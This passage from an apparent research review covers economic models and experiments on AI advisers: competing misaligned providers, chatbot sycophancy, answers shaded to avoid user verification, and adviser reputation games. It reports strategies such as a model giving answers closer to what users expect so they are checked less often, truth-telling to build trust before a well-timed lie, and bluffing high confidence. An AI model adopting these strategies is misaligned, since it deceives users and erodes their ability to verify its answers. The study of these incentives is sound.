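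Under these assumptions, her payoff falls short of what she could get with everybody's information by at most the sum of 2ε, the loss from imprecise choice, and an estimation error term that shrinks very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two actions, λ = 10 and a 2% chance that the conversation fails to reach agreement, the bound guarantees that the losses other than 2ε stay below about 0.23 only if the conversation lasts more than 10²⁴ rounds. Real conversations may reach agreement far sooner than this worst case, but the bound gives no practical assurance about a chat of ten or twenty turns.

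### A user who picks one adviser

The other result needs no assumption about what she can learn. She tries out all the advisers, works out which would give her the highest average payoff, and from then on talks only to that one, though the providers she rejects still care what she does.

Her equilibrium payoff V is at least V* − 2ε, where V* is the payoff an aligned adviser could get her within the limits of the conversation, even if those limits prevent it from telling her the best action. Suppose V were lower. Then any provider that switched to the aligned rule would win her over, and the outcome would be the same whichever one switched. Since no provider wants to switch in equilibrium, adding up their inequalities as before gives V ≥ V* − 2ε, a contradiction.

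Her trial has to measure the advice's actual value to her, because if she judges it by how helpful the answers seem, the providers will compete on seeming helpful. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that optimising language models to win over audiences, as sellers, election candidates and influencers try to do, could make them misaligned even when they were instructed to stay truthful.

### Tests of the market condition

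Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of models can match someone's preferences better than any single model does. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini simulated the user, with instructions to judge 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset like an ordinary person. The advisers were the same model given 100 rewordings of those instructions. In another test, the user's preferences were the average human ratings of films in the MovieLens dataset, and the advisers were a model given 100 versions of a prompt to rate films like an average viewer. The researchers fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest.

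With all 100 advisers and weights adding up to 1, the best combination had a mean squared error 52% lower than the best single adviser's on ETHICS and 71% lower on MovieLens. When the weights could have any sum, the reductions were 52% and 75%, and the combinations used only about 18 and 26 advisers. But a plain average of the advisers did worse on MovieLens than the best single adviser, which suggests that their errors were partly in the same direction.

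A third test used OpinionQA, a dataset that pairs people's answers to Pew opinion surveys with those of nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen respondents on each of four survey panels, the best combination of models consistently matched a person's answers better than the best single model did.

These tests support the idea that a varied group can match a person more closely than any of its members does. They fall short of testing the theorem's condition, because they measured average error and the condition limits the error for every action in every state. They also compared opinions rather than incentives. A model may rate films exactly as the user does even if its provider earns a commission on some of them.

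Collina and colleagues also argue that market alignment could arise by chance. If every developer tries to match the user's payoff but makes independent, random errors, the errors cancel out in a large enough market. By their formula, with ten actions and ten states, 415 advisers are enough for a 95% chance that the error is at most 0.1. Fewer might be enough, especially with well-chosen weights, but only a handful of companies build leading models.

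The misses may not be independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3. On one leaderboard that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and more accurate models had more correlated errors. These are errors of knowledge rather than of aims, so they mainly lower V*, the payoff an aligned adviser could deliver. But models that learn the same mistakes from similar data and training methods could well pick up the same biases, and averaging doesn't remove a bias they all have.

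### Simulated markets

To test the conclusion as well as the condition, Collina and colleagues computed equilibria of the game in which the user picks one adviser. They used small payoff tables with up to six advisers, and each adviser's rule named an action for each state. The user's payoff never fell below V* − 2ε and usually exceeded it, though the two were sometimes equal. In most cases, the payoff rose markedly when a second adviser joined the first.

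One of their tables illustrates the competition with three states, taken here as equally likely. In each state, the user gets 0.92 from the action that is best for her and 0.78 from a safe action. Every adviser gets 0.70 from the safe action. The user's best action gives 0.95 to one adviser, a different one in each state, and 0.10 to the others.

When the first adviser has no competitors, it recommends the best action in state 1, where it shares the decision-maker's interest, and the safe action elsewhere, which gives her 0.827 on average. A second adviser can get her to switch by following the same rule but also recommending the best action in state 2, which raises her average payoff to 0.873. The third then replaces the second by adding the best action in state 3, which raises it to 0.92. Each new adviser adds only the improvement that benefits it, and keeps the earlier ones because she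 would otherwise reject it. The first three advisers get about 0.38 each on average and any others get 0.10, although each would have got 0.70 if they had all agreed to recommend the safe action in every state.

Real providers might not find such an equilibrium. Yachbes and Tardos cite a result by Hossain and colleagues that even computing one sender's best reply to the others is NP-hard in general, so no known method is efficient in every case. The step-by-step bidding worked in small tables, but a real conversation rule is a large model that takes months to train, so a provider can't easily test every alternative.

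### Users with different preferences

The models so far have one user, or many with identical preferences. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to users with different preferences, each of whom picks one provider. It compares a personalised game, in which a provider can offer each user a separate rule, with an anonymous game, in which a provider offers all users the same public rule.

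The weaker condition requires each provider's payoff to be approximately a sum of separate terms, one for each user's action, and each user's payoff to be close to a non-negative combination of the terms that concern her. Only some of the providers have to meet it. In the personalised game, every user then does about as well in every equilibrium as she would with an aligned adviser that knows what all the providers know. The proof applies the earlier argument to one user at a time, which works because a provider can improve its offer to one user without changing what anyone else sees.

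In the anonymous game, the same condition can leave everybody uninformed. Suppose there are two users and 20 equally likely states. Each user gets 1 for naming the state correctly and 0.1 for opting out, so a user who knows nothing opts out. Provider 1 gets 1/4 if user 1 names the state correctly and 3/4 if user 2 opts out. Provider 2 has the same payoffs with the users swapped. If both providers say nothing, each gets 3/4. If either provider publicly revealed the state, both users would name it correctly and that provider would get only 1/4. Neither provider therefore reveals it, and both users get 0.1.

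With personalised rules, provider 1 can raise its payoff to 1 by informing user 1 and telling user 2 nothing. Provider 2 has the same incentive to inform user 2. Both users therefore end up informed and get a payoff of 1, while each provider's payoff drops to 1/4. Collina and colleagues compare this to a classic pricing result by Thisse and Vives, in which competing firms drive prices down when they can charge each customer a different price.

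If anonymous advisers can reveal all they know, they can still serve everyone under a stronger condition, which is that each provider's payoff is close to a non-negative combination of the users' payoffs. But a new user can break this guarantee. In one example, a provider tells its only user the truth, and she gets a payoff of 1. When a second user arrives, the provider would much rather she opted out, so it stops informing anybody, and the first user's payoff falls to 2/3. In the personalised game, a newcomer can't take away existing users' guarantees.

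A test on OpinionQA treated demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. The weaker condition fitted better as the number of models grew. Among the political ideology groups, very conservative respondents were the hardest to match. The fitting error was 30–40% larger for the stronger condition than for the weaker one, and the theorem also multiplies that error by a factor that depends on how well the best-placed provider serves each group. With a single provider, the factor for the worst-served group ranged from about 7 to over 10,000, but adding one or two providers greatly reduced it.

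The case for personalisation depends on each user knowing how much the rule she is offered benefits her. The models that Williams and Carroll trained on user feedback also treated people differently, manipulating the few who were vulnerable. Competition would correct this only if those users could tell that another adviser was better for them.

### A professional who expects a second opinion

The rival adviser may also be a person. A client might hear a financial planner's recommendation and then ask a chatbot, and the planner may anticipate this. Liu and Sinchaisri model an adviser, either a professional or an institution's own system, that knows what the client's personal AI would say but not whether she will ask it.

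The client has an initial estimate x₀ and hears the professional's recommendation s. With probability p, she also gets the AI's recommendation z. She averages what she has, giving her own estimate a weight of 1, the professional's α and the AI's β:

without the AI: (x₀ + αs) / (1 + α)

with the AI: (x₀ + αs + βz) / (1 + α + β)

The professional wants her decision to be close to a target T, which may be the truth or something that suits the professional's employer. To minimise the average squared distance from T, the best recommendation is

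s = T + (T − x₀)/α + Δ(T − z).

The second term corrects for her initial estimate. The third pushes against the AI, with a strength that depends on p and on the AI's relative influence t = β/(1 + α):

Δ = (1 + 1/α) · pt / ((1 − p)(1 + t)² + p).

Suppose a client should save $1,000 a month, and both her first guess and the planner's target are that amount. The chatbot would recommend $1,300. She trusts all three estimates equally, so α and β are both 1.

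| Chance that she asks the AI | Planner recommends | She saves if she doesn't ask | She saves if she asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 | – |
| 50% | $908 | $954 | $1,069 |
| 100% | $700 | – | $1,000 |

When the planner knows whether she will ask the chatbot, one recommendation can bring her to exactly $1,000. When there is a 50% chance that she will ask, the recommendation has to be a compromise, and her typical error (the root of the average squared error) is $59. That is less than the $71 error if the planner just said $1,000, but without the chatbot the error would be zero. The planner's task is hardest when she asks the chatbot 60% of the time.

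The client who never opens the chatbot also ends up $46 short, because the planner allowed for the chance that she would use it. The guarantee that an adviser cannot hurt a user who is free to ignore it applies only when nobody else reacts to the adviser, and here the planner does. The harm also depends on the model's assumption that the client takes the planner's recommendation at face value. If she understood that the planner was aiming low, she could correct for it.

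More trust in the AI always makes the planner's problem worse, but it doesn't always make the planner push harder. When p is 50%, the planner pushes hardest at t = 1.41. Beyond that, the AI's advice dominates whenever she consults it, and a more extreme recommendation from the planner mostly misleads her when she doesn't consult the AI. If she believes the AI knows personal facts that the planner lacks, the AI's relative influence and the planner's remaining error both grow.

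Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting experiment, the City Manager Game, with 69 participants on a university course. In each of 32 main rounds, a participant made a forecast about a city, such as how many people would apply for a grant, then saw advice and revised the forecast. The advice consisted of preset numbers with labels such as "enterprise AI", which represented the professional, and "personal AI". When participants saw both, their final forecasts put a weight of 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. This gives a relative influence t of 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.60.

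In other rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% of rounds with a ten-character code, partly because many attempts at the longer code failed. Participants varied widely, with 20 of the 69 never obtaining the advice and three always obtaining it. In the two rounds with four-character codes, 28 people obtained it neither time and 29 both times. If everyone had been equally likely to obtain it, those numbers would have been about 17 and 18. A professional who knows a client's habits may therefore be much less uncertain about whether the client will consult the AI than the average consultation rate implies.

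The last part of the experiment tested a simple form of pushing back. The enterprise AI's number was as far from the true outcome as the personal AI's, but on the other side, so the average of the two was exactly right. The average error in participants' final forecasts was 24.9, compared with 30.3 when the enterprise AI's advice was unadjusted. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5, so the experiment doesn't establish that pushing back helped. Unlike the optimal rule in the model, this rule didn't account for the weight participants kept on their own first forecasts, which was about a third in the earlier rounds. The researchers also used the true outcome to set the adjustment, but a real planner would have to estimate that outcome.

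## Sycophancy when users anticipate it or check answers

Competition between advisers doesn't remove a bias that all of them share, and sycophancy seems to be one. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages, each mentioning which way the user leaned, to 102 language models from 17 companies. Every model raised more arguments, on average, for the user's leaning than against it. A user who can't escape this bias by switching advisers can allow for it when she interprets an answer, or check the answer against another source. A provider that knows how she checks may then want its adviser to say something different.

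### Subtracting the expected lean

In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, two users want to choose the best action but start from different views. Suppose each is deciding what percentage of her savings to put into a fund. One thinks 60 is best and the other thinks 40. The adviser has a noisy estimate s of the best figure. It dislikes misreporting s, but it also likes to send messages on the user's side, so its payoff from a message m is

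−(m − s)² + 2βdm,

where d is +1 for the user leaning up and −1 for the user leaning down, and β is the adviser's level of sycophancy. This payoff is highest at m = s + βd. If s is 52 and β is 5, the adviser tells the first user 57 and the second 47.

If users expect a lean of 5, they correct for it and both recover the estimate of 52. If each then gives that estimate the same weight as her own initial view, they invest 56 and 46, and the gap between them falls from 20 to 10. They would make the same choices with a lean of 30 if they expected it.

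In general, let w be the weight they give the adviser's estimate, Δμ the initial gap between them and β̄ the lean they expect. Advice then changes the gap by

w[2(β − β̄) − Δμ].

Only the unexpected part of the lean matters. If users expect a lean of 5 points and it is actually 10, they read the estimate as 57 and 47 and invest 58.5 and 43.5. Naive users who expect no lean make the same mistake when the lean is 5. Each user ends up 2.5 points further towards her own side than the evidence warrants, but the gap between them still shrinks from 20 to 15. Advice widens the gap only if the unexpected lean is more than half the initial gap, here more than 10 points.

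Discounting works in this model because the adviser's payoff depends on its message and not on the user's action. A cheap-talk adviser whose payoff rose with the user's investment would respond to discounting by exaggerating further. The lean also has to be predictable. The equal weights above would be right if the users' initial views and the adviser's estimate each had a standard deviation of 10 and the lean were known exactly. If the lean also varied with a standard deviation of 10, a rational user would give the message a weight of only one third, and the gap would shrink to 13.3 on average.

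The model also assumes that the adviser biases its advice by shifting a number, and a user who knows the size of the shift can undo it completely. Real chatbots often bias their advice by choosing which arguments to mention. As the two-product example showed, even a user who understands this selection can't recover what the adviser left out.

### An experiment with 30 decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 US adults in March 2026 to test how sycophantic advice affects real choices. Each faced ten of 30 decision tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, or deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. In about a third of the tasks, they then decided without a chat. In the rest, they talked for about three minutes to a chatbot running GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 before deciding. Half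 of these chats used instructions meant to imitate ChatGPT, and the other half used instructions that also encouraged the chatbot to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the chance of raising an argument when it favors the user's leaning | 28.7 points | 58.7 points |
| Share of arguments that support the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
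| Change in the gap between people with opposite leanings, compared with no chat | −0.22 SD | −0.03 SD |

Without a chat, the choices of people with opposite leanings were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by about a fifth, although most of its arguments supported what people already thought. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. It did not widen significantly in any task, though it came closest to doing so in one about how much to pay for coffee.

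Participants were not immune to sycophancy, since adding it almost eliminated the convergence. But even the more sycophantic chatbot didn't push them further apart than they would have been without a chat.

These results fit the model, but they don't show that people subtract the lean. If participants correctly expected the ordinary chatbot's lean, the formula implies that they gave its advice a weight of about 0.21 and that the extra sycophancy was equivalent to an unexpected lean of 0.44 SD. Naive participants who gave the advice more weight could have produced the same results. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that people who used AI at least weekly converged more, as one would expect if they had learned from experience how much chatbots lean. But frequent users also found the chats more useful, so they may have converged more because they trusted the chatbots more.

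The evidence that the chats conveyed useful information is better. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced participants' errors by 0.12 SD. Choices also converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more checkable facts, though this is only a correlation.

Most experts did not predict the convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the results. About 85% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82.3% expected a sycophantic chatbot to make choices diverge. The survey had just drawn their attention to sycophancy, which may have made them expect more harm from it.

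### Whether users want more agreement

Participants didn't prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. The differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant, but they give providers no reason to add sycophancy. Across the 102 other models, Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024.

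A provider that removes sycophancy might still lose some approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version instructed to put accuracy before agreement got an average satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the unmodified model. Two versions with added sycophancy did no better than the unmodified one.

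In a separate test, the researchers asked each version factual questions and then repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer. At the end, the accuracy-first version was still right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified model. Users thus gave lower ratings to the version that stayed accurate more often under pressure. However, its instructions may have changed its tone as well as how often it disagreed, so users may have disliked the tone more than the disagreement.

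### Whether a warning helps

If users can correct for a bias they expect, warning them about it should help. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng et al., 2026) tested this with 2,610 people. Each participant talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the chatbot was instructed to treat the participant's behavior as justified. Some participants saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong.

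The warning made people trust the chatbot slightly less and rate it as less objective. It had no reliable effect on how right they thought they were or on whether they intended to repair the relationship. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, a user who learns to expect more bias in her favor should become less confident that she is right, so this result counts against the idea that people simply subtract the bias they expect.

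The experiment can't rule out a small benefit, because the 95% interval for the effect on feeling in the right runs from a reduction of 0.19 SD to an increase of 0.03 SD. The banner also didn't say how much the chatbot favored the user, so participants who wanted to correct for this would have had to guess by how much.

### Examples chosen to fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a user who doesn't correct for a chatbot's sycophancy at all. She tells the chatbot her hypothesis, it generates examples as though the hypothesis were true, and she treats them as new evidence.

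Suppose hypotheses A and B are equally likely, and a user guesses A. A genuine example points to A 80% of the time if A is true and 20% of the time if B is true. The chatbot draws its example as if A were true. With probability 0.8 the example points to A and she becomes 80% confident in A. Otherwise it points to B and her confidence in A falls to 20%. On average her confidence rises from 50% to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, although the chatbot used no information about which hypothesis is true.

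A user who guessed B would become more confident in B by the same amount. If half of all users guess each way, their average belief in A stays at 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove in general that users as a group get no closer to the truth, while a user who keeps to one hypothesis becomes increasingly sure of it. A user who knew how the chatbot chose its examples would ignore them and stay at 50%, because they contain no information about the truth. Unlike Conlon and Schwardmann's users, she couldn't learn anything by correcting for the lean.

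Batista and Griffiths tested the theory on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural guess is something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from GPT-5.1. The sequences were meant to fit the true rule, except in the default version, where GPT-5.1 had no instructions on how to choose them.

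| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a fixed list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behavior | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. The comparison with random sequences may somewhat exaggerate the difference, because 16.1% of the people who saw random sequences gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose sequences fitted their guess.

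These results are compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's. The puzzle experiment compares a sycophantic chatbot with an unbiased source and has no group that worked without a chatbot. A sycophantic adviser can be better than none and still much worse than an impartial one. Likewise, in the 30 decision tasks, the less sycophantic of the two chatbots moved people further from their initial leanings.

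The chatbots also gave different kinds of help. In the puzzle, participants got only a few sequences, and sequences that fit a wrong guess don't show what is wrong with it. In the decision tasks, the ordinary chatbot could explain the problem, and 38% of its arguments went against the user's leaning. Users' answers can also converge and still be wrong. If everyone wrongly guesses "up by two", there are no opposite leanings to compare, so a measure of the gap between them would miss the error.

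The two theories disagree about whether users see through the selection. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who do and users who don't, over conversations of 100 rounds. In each round the user states an opinion, and the chatbot reports either a random piece of evidence or whatever best supports that opinion. If the chatbot always chooses supporting evidence and can invent it, a user who believes it is impartial becomes 99% sure of something false in half of the conversations.

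Users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic, and learn how sycophantic it is as they go, make this mistake far less often. At many levels of sycophancy, they still make it more often than they would with an impartial chatbot, even if the sycophantic one can only select among true facts. But a user who starts at fifty-fifty can become 99% sure of a falsehood only if the evidence favors it by 99 to 1. If she interprets the chatbot correctly, evidence this misleading can turn up in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Most of the danger in these simulations therefore comes from misunderstanding the chatbot.

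### A provider that wants its model to look reliable

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that sycophancy can arise even when the adviser, unlike those discussed so far, has no direct reason to agree with the user. In the paper's model, a company advertises how reliable its AI is, perhaps based on its mathematics scores. A user with a question about something else doesn't know whether the AI is equally reliable there, and the company wants her to think it is. The company commits in advance to a rule for turning the AI's best estimate into an answer. She knows the rule, but not whether the answer came from an AI as reliable as advertised, which would report its best estimate honestly, or from a less reliable one, which would follow the rule.

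Suppose she wants to know what a shop is worth. Before the model looks at the evidence, she and the provider both expect $100,000, with a standard deviation of $10,000. A model as good as advertised would give its own evidence a weight of H and this shared prior the remaining weight. The actual model has weaker evidence, which it should give a weight of L. Cheng and Reshidi's illustration uses H = 0.97 and L = 0.3. If the evidence points to $120,000, the advertised model would answer $119,400, but the actual model's best estimate is $106,000.

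A better model's answers therefore tend to be further from the user's prior. The advertised model's answers would have a standard deviation of about $9,800, compared with about $5,500 for honest answers from the actual model. An answer is sycophantic if it is closer to the user's prior than the model's own best estimate is, and exaggerated if it is further away.

The provider wants the user's log odds that the model is as good as advertised to be as high as possible on average. This stands in for a longer relationship, in which she leaves once she is convinced that the model is worse. Cheng and Reshidi show that the provider's loss has three parts:

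loss = D(answers ‖ advertised answers) + D₀ E[α] + E[α(r − t)²] / (2v).

The model's best estimate is t and its answer is r, both measured from the prior in units of $10,000. She checks the answer and learns the truth with probability α, and v = 1 − H is the variance of the advertised model's errors.

The imitation loss, D(answers ‖ advertised answers), measures how much the distribution of the model's answers differs from that of the advertised model's answers. It arises even if she never checks, because giving any answer unusually often counts against the weak model. The loss is 0.24 when the model answers honestly.

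The exposure loss, D₀ E[α], arises because checks reveal the weak model's larger errors, even when it is honest. Its best estimates typically miss by about $8,400, compared with $1,700 for the advertised model. The average loss per check is

D₀ = ½[(1 − L)/(1 − H) − 1 − ln((1 − L)/(1 − H))],

or about 9.6 in this example. That is equivalent to dividing her odds that the model is as good as advertised by almost 15,000.

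The distortion loss, E[α(r − t)²] / (2v), is the extra damage from moving an answer away from the best estimate, which tends to put it further from the truth. The provider suffers this loss only when the user checks the answer.

### Why constant checking leads to exaggeration

If the user checks every answer with the same probability a, the exposure loss is the same whatever the model says. The provider then only has to balance imitation against distortion. Its best rule multiplies the distance between the model's best estimate and the prior by a factor k, which solves

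1/k − (L/H)k = aL(k − 1)/(1 − H).

| Share of answers she checks | k | Answer when the best estimate is $106,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.80 | $110,800 |
| 25% | 1.19 | $107,100 |
| 100% | 1.06 | $106,400 |

More checking reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. When the user checks, the loss from exaggerating grows with the square of the exaggeration. Exaggerating also makes the answers look more like the advertised model's, and that benefit grows in direct proportion. For a small enough exaggeration the benefit is larger than the loss, so complete honesty is never the provider's best rule.

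This reverses Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2006 result, in which a weak source looks better by agreeing with what people expect. In their model, the question has only two possible answers. If the truth is yes 70% of the time, a perfect source says yes 70% of the time, but a source that is right 80% of the time says yes only 62% of the time. The weaker source has to give the expected answer more often to resemble the perfect one. When the answer is an estimate on a continuous scale, the better source departs further from what people expect, so the weaker one has to exaggerate to resemble it.

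### Why checking surprises leads to sycophancy

Now suppose the user is more likely to check an answer that surprises her. In Cheng and Reshidi's illustration, she never checks an answer of exactly $100,000, which is her prior estimate, but she checks $101,000 about 2% of the time, $103,000 15% of the time and $106,000 24% of the time. The rate levels off at 25%. Her probability of checking is α(d) = 0.25(1 − e^(−10d²)), where d is the answer's distance from her prior estimate in units of $10,000.

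If the model's best estimate is $103,000, answering $102,000 cuts the chance of a check from 15% to 8%. Since a check adds 9.6 to the provider's loss on average, this reduces the exposure loss by about 0.63, while the distortion loss is only about 0.01. The provider can't move every answer toward $100,000 this way, because too many answers near that figure would look unlike the advertised model's and raise the imitation loss.

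The best rule, which Cheng and Reshidi compute numerically, moves estimates between roughly $92,000 and $108,000 towards $100,000. About 85% of the model's estimates fall in this range. The rule exaggerates estimates further from $100,000, where the checking rate has levelled off. Stretching every answer by a factor of 1.19 was best when she checked a quarter of all answers, but it would now give the provider a total loss of 1.80, compared with 1.73 for honesty.

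More generally, Cheng and Reshidi prove that every optimal rule is sycophantic for some estimates if the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones. Each check does more damage as the advertised reliability approaches perfection, so sycophancy spreads across any given range where the user checks answers more often the more surprising they are.

Sycophancy fades as the model becomes nearly as good as advertised. It also fades as the model becomes nearly useless on a topic, because its honest answers would then all be close to the prior, and the provider would have to spread them out to make the model look informed. The gap between advertised and actual reliability therefore doesn't by itself predict how sycophantic a model will be.

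The theory implies that sycophancy should vary by topic. Cheng and Reshidi cite a benchmark by Çelebi and colleagues in which models accepted a self-described expert's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. This result is consistent with the theory, but a model might also defer more on law because it has lower confidence in the answer.

### Whether users would keep checking this way

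Some people say they check surprising answers more. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how people deal with AI errors, 38% of participants said they always verified answers and 51% said they did so selectively. Some of them checked when an answer seemed wrong or strange, while others considered how much depended on it. These are self-reports, and they don't show how steeply checking rises with surprise.

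A more basic difficulty is that Cheng and Reshidi take the user's checking rule as given, so she doesn't adapt to the provider even though it adapts to her rule. In an appendix, they ask when a rational user who received honest answers would choose to check surprising ones more often. If she only wants an accurate estimate, she should check them less often, because a surprising answer is more likely to come from a reliable model.

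In the shop example, suppose she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is as good as advertised. An honest answer of $100,000 lowers that to 36% and leaves her estimate of the shop's value with a standard deviation of about $6,800. An honest answer of $115,000 raises it to 88% and leaves a standard deviation of about $3,300. She therefore has more to learn by checking the $100,000 answer, even though it didn't surprise her.

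Checking surprising answers can still be rational if they raise the stakes. An answer of $115,000 might lead a shop owner to sell her shop, while $100,000 would leave her plans unchanged. Cheng and Reshidi show that checking is rational in such cases only if the stakes rise faster than her uncertainty falls as answers become more surprising.

Even this analysis assumes that the answers are honest, and under the provider's best rule they aren't. A user who realised that the provider had shaded unsurprising answers to avoid a check might start checking those instead, and the provider would then want a different rule. Cheng and Reshidi don't solve for an equilibrium in which both sides adapt.

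They also don't model what she does with the answer, so we can't tell from the theory how much the shading harms her decisions. The provider's rule never reverses the order of the model's estimates. If she knew she faced the weaker model, she could therefore work back from its answer to its best estimate, much as Conlon and Schwardmann's users subtract a lean they expect. But she doesn't know which model she faces. If she could instead commit to checking a random quarter of all answers, however unsurprising, the provider would no longer gain by shading them towards her view, but the weaker model would exaggerate by 19%.

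## Reputation and reported confidence over repeated consultations

A user who returns to the same adviser can judge it by its record as well as by checking individual answers. If she stops listening to an adviser whose advice turns out badly, even a misaligned adviser has a reason to be accurate now so that she keeps listening. But the adviser may use a good record to mislead her when more is at stake, and wanting a good reputation can make even an honest adviser give worse advice.

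### Credibility that an adviser can spend

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives she doesn't know. The adviser earns her trust by being consistently accurate, so a hostile adviser can do well by telling the truth for a while, then lying once a lie is worth more to it than being believed in future.

Suppose a user thinks her adviser is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and that a friendly adviser always tells the truth. If a hostile adviser would tell the truth on a minor question half the time, an accurate answer raises the chance that hers is friendly from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 67%. If a hostile adviser would always tell the truth on minor questions, an accurate answer leaves that chance at 50%. A good record on questions where the adviser had little to gain by lying is weak evidence of what it will do when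 it has a lot to gain.

In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), people played a repeated game with one key round that mattered more than the others. About a quarter of the time, senders whose interests conflicted with the receiver's told the truth until the key round and then lied. This strategy earned more than the others observed, because most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were not cautious in the key round.

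### Honest advisers who avoid looking biased

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that reputation can also distort the advice of an adviser who wants exactly what the user wants. Suppose a user asks a shopping assistant whether a product is good, and she thinks it is equally likely to be good or bad. Half of all assistants share her interests, and their information is right 75% of the time. The other half just want her to buy. She later finds out whether the product was good.

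If honest assistants report what they know and biased ones always say "buy", Bayes' rule gives the following chances that her assistant is honest:

| Advice | Product turns out good | Product turns out bad |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy" | 43% | 20% |
| "Don't buy" | 100% | 100% |

Even a correct "buy" lowers the assistant's reputation from 50% to 43%, because biased assistants recommend every good product and honest ones fail to recommend a quarter of them. An honest assistant that wants the buyer to follow its future advice may therefore tell her not to buy a product that it believes is good.

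Morris proves that if later decisions matter enough compared with the current one, the current advice carries no information in any equilibrium. Honest assistants would say "don't buy" so often that the user would learn little from it, and biased assistants would no longer gain by saying "buy".

Reputation can also benefit the user, because a biased adviser may moderate its advice and she learns something about which kind of adviser she has. Morris finds that reputation can help or hurt the user overall, but when the current decision matters more than later ones, honest advisers can tell the truth in equilibrium and the user gains. The problem also depends on the honest adviser caring only about the user's decisions. One that valued telling the truth for its own sake would be less likely to distort its advice.

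### The Confidence Game

An AI adviser may also have to report how likely it is to succeed at a task. In the Confidence Game of Arghal and colleagues, a user faces two tasks in turn. Before each, the adviser privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. The user then either delegates the task for a fee or does it herself, which takes effort but always works. She sees how well the adviser does only if she delegates.

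She doesn't know whether the adviser is honest or strategic, or how able it is. An honest adviser always reports its confidence truthfully, while a strategic one maximises its fees. Morris's problem can't arise here, because the honest adviser never considers its reputation. A more able adviser finds more tasks easy.

In the experimental version, a completed task is worth 1 to the user, the effort of doing it herself reduces her payoff by 0.50, and the fee is 0.10. The adviser succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. 80% of tasks are easy for an able adviser, and 20% are easy for a less able one.

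She gets 0.50 by doing a task herself. If the adviser's chance of success is ρ, she gets ρ − 0.10 on average by delegating. Her delegation threshold is therefore 0.60. With reward r, effort e and fee c, the general formula is

ρ* = 1 − (e − c)/r.

If she knew which tasks were easy, she would delegate those and do the rest herself.

Now suppose strategic advisers report high confidence on every task. A high report then comes either from an easy task or from a strategic adviser bluffing about a hard one. The trust index Ψ is the odds that the task is easy. If h is the chance that the adviser is honest and θ is the chance that a task is easy, then at the start of the game

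Ψ = θ / [(1 − h)(1 − θ)].

The user delegates after a high report if Ψ is at least (ρ* − 0.15)/(0.85 − ρ*), which is 0.45/0.25 = 1.8.

A user who thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is honest and a 50% chance that it is able has θ = 0.5 and Ψ = 2. After a high report, she believes there is a 2/3 chance that the task is easy and a 61.7% chance that the adviser will succeed, so she delegates. If she thought the chance of honesty was only 30%, Ψ would be 1.43 and the chance of success would be 56%, and she would do the task herself whatever the adviser reported.

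### Why honest reporting is not an equilibrium

In the last round, a strategic adviser has no future fees to protect, so if reporting high confidence gets it hired, it reports high confidence on hard tasks too.

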